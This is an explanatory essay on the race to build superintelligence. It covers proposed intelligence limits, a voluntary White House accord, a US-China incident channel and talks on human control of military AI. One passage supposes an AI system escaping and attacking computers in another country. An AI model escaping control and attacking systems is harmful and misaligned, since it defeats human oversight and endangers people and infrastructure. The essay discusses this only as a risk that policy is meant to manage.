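Within hours Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a statement of their own, proposing flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans a superintelligence could become. Such a limit would reduce the prize. Halving V from 4 to 2 would cut the advantage of leading from 2.2 to 0.6, and a slightly stricter limit would remove it. But a company would have to trust that its rivals were observing the limit, and there is no agreed way to measure how much more intelligent than humans an AI is.

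Fudenberg and Koh cite critics, among them the writer Cory Doctorow, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already ahead. A leading company that wanted to keep smaller competitors out might ask for much the same rules as one that feared a catastrophe.

### Did governments slow down?

Companies can lose customers or face a lawsuit after an accident. Governments have fewer such reasons to stop, and in Tan's view they have more to lose by coming second. Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026) reports that in mid-September Trump rejected guardrails on AI, insisting that it needed only a strong and smart president.

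On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit described the terms in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that breaks it risks little more than embarrassment. It may make the companies' practices easier to see but doesn't impose the penalty Tan thinks is necessary.

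Meanwhile, after Xi visited Washington in late September, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz reported that the dialogue would meet by November (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (*China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

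If an AI system escaped and attacked computers in the other country, the victim's government could learn through an incident channel, before retaliating, that the attack was an accident. That would reduce the risk of war, but it wouldn't stop either side from training the next system.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Afterwards the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government included this in a written statement after the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that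 Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

The military understanding deals with how armies use AI, so a country could honour it while racing to build AGI. Trump went further on 20 November, announcing that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI because the technology might be "too super". This was a striking change from September. But he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same briefing he said that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would keep pushing for new data centres in the United States, which suggests that the country still wants to win the race.

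Fear of a shared catastrophe may have contributed to Trump's change of tone, but he had more immediate worries. Voters had just shown in the midterm elections that they opposed the unlimited growth of data centres. In November, technical failures also halted air travel nationwide, interrupted Microsoft's email services and disrupted the National Security Agency's network. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* blamed the failures on repairs to software flaws that AI had found, but the top American intelligence official described them as separate maintenance and technical problems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump ousts cyber director after tech outages spark criticism*.

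If AI did play a part, these failures were closer to Tan's power grid example than the July breaches were, because they affected ordinary people. The White House's most concrete response was to replace its national cyber director. Voter anger hurts one government and not its rival, so it can restrain a president in a way that, according to Tan, the size of the catastrophe cannot.

The incidents may have been too small to slow the race. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that deadly mistakes by military AI would recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Tan would reply that reconsidering isn't enough unless it leads to new rules.

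Some politicians want those rules soon. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and one of them, Representative Yassamin Ansari, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A law like the one Amodei proposes could change the race between American companies, but it would not bind their Chinese competitors. The American government could still see a reason to hurry unless China accepted similar limits. Trump has promised joint guardrails but has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.
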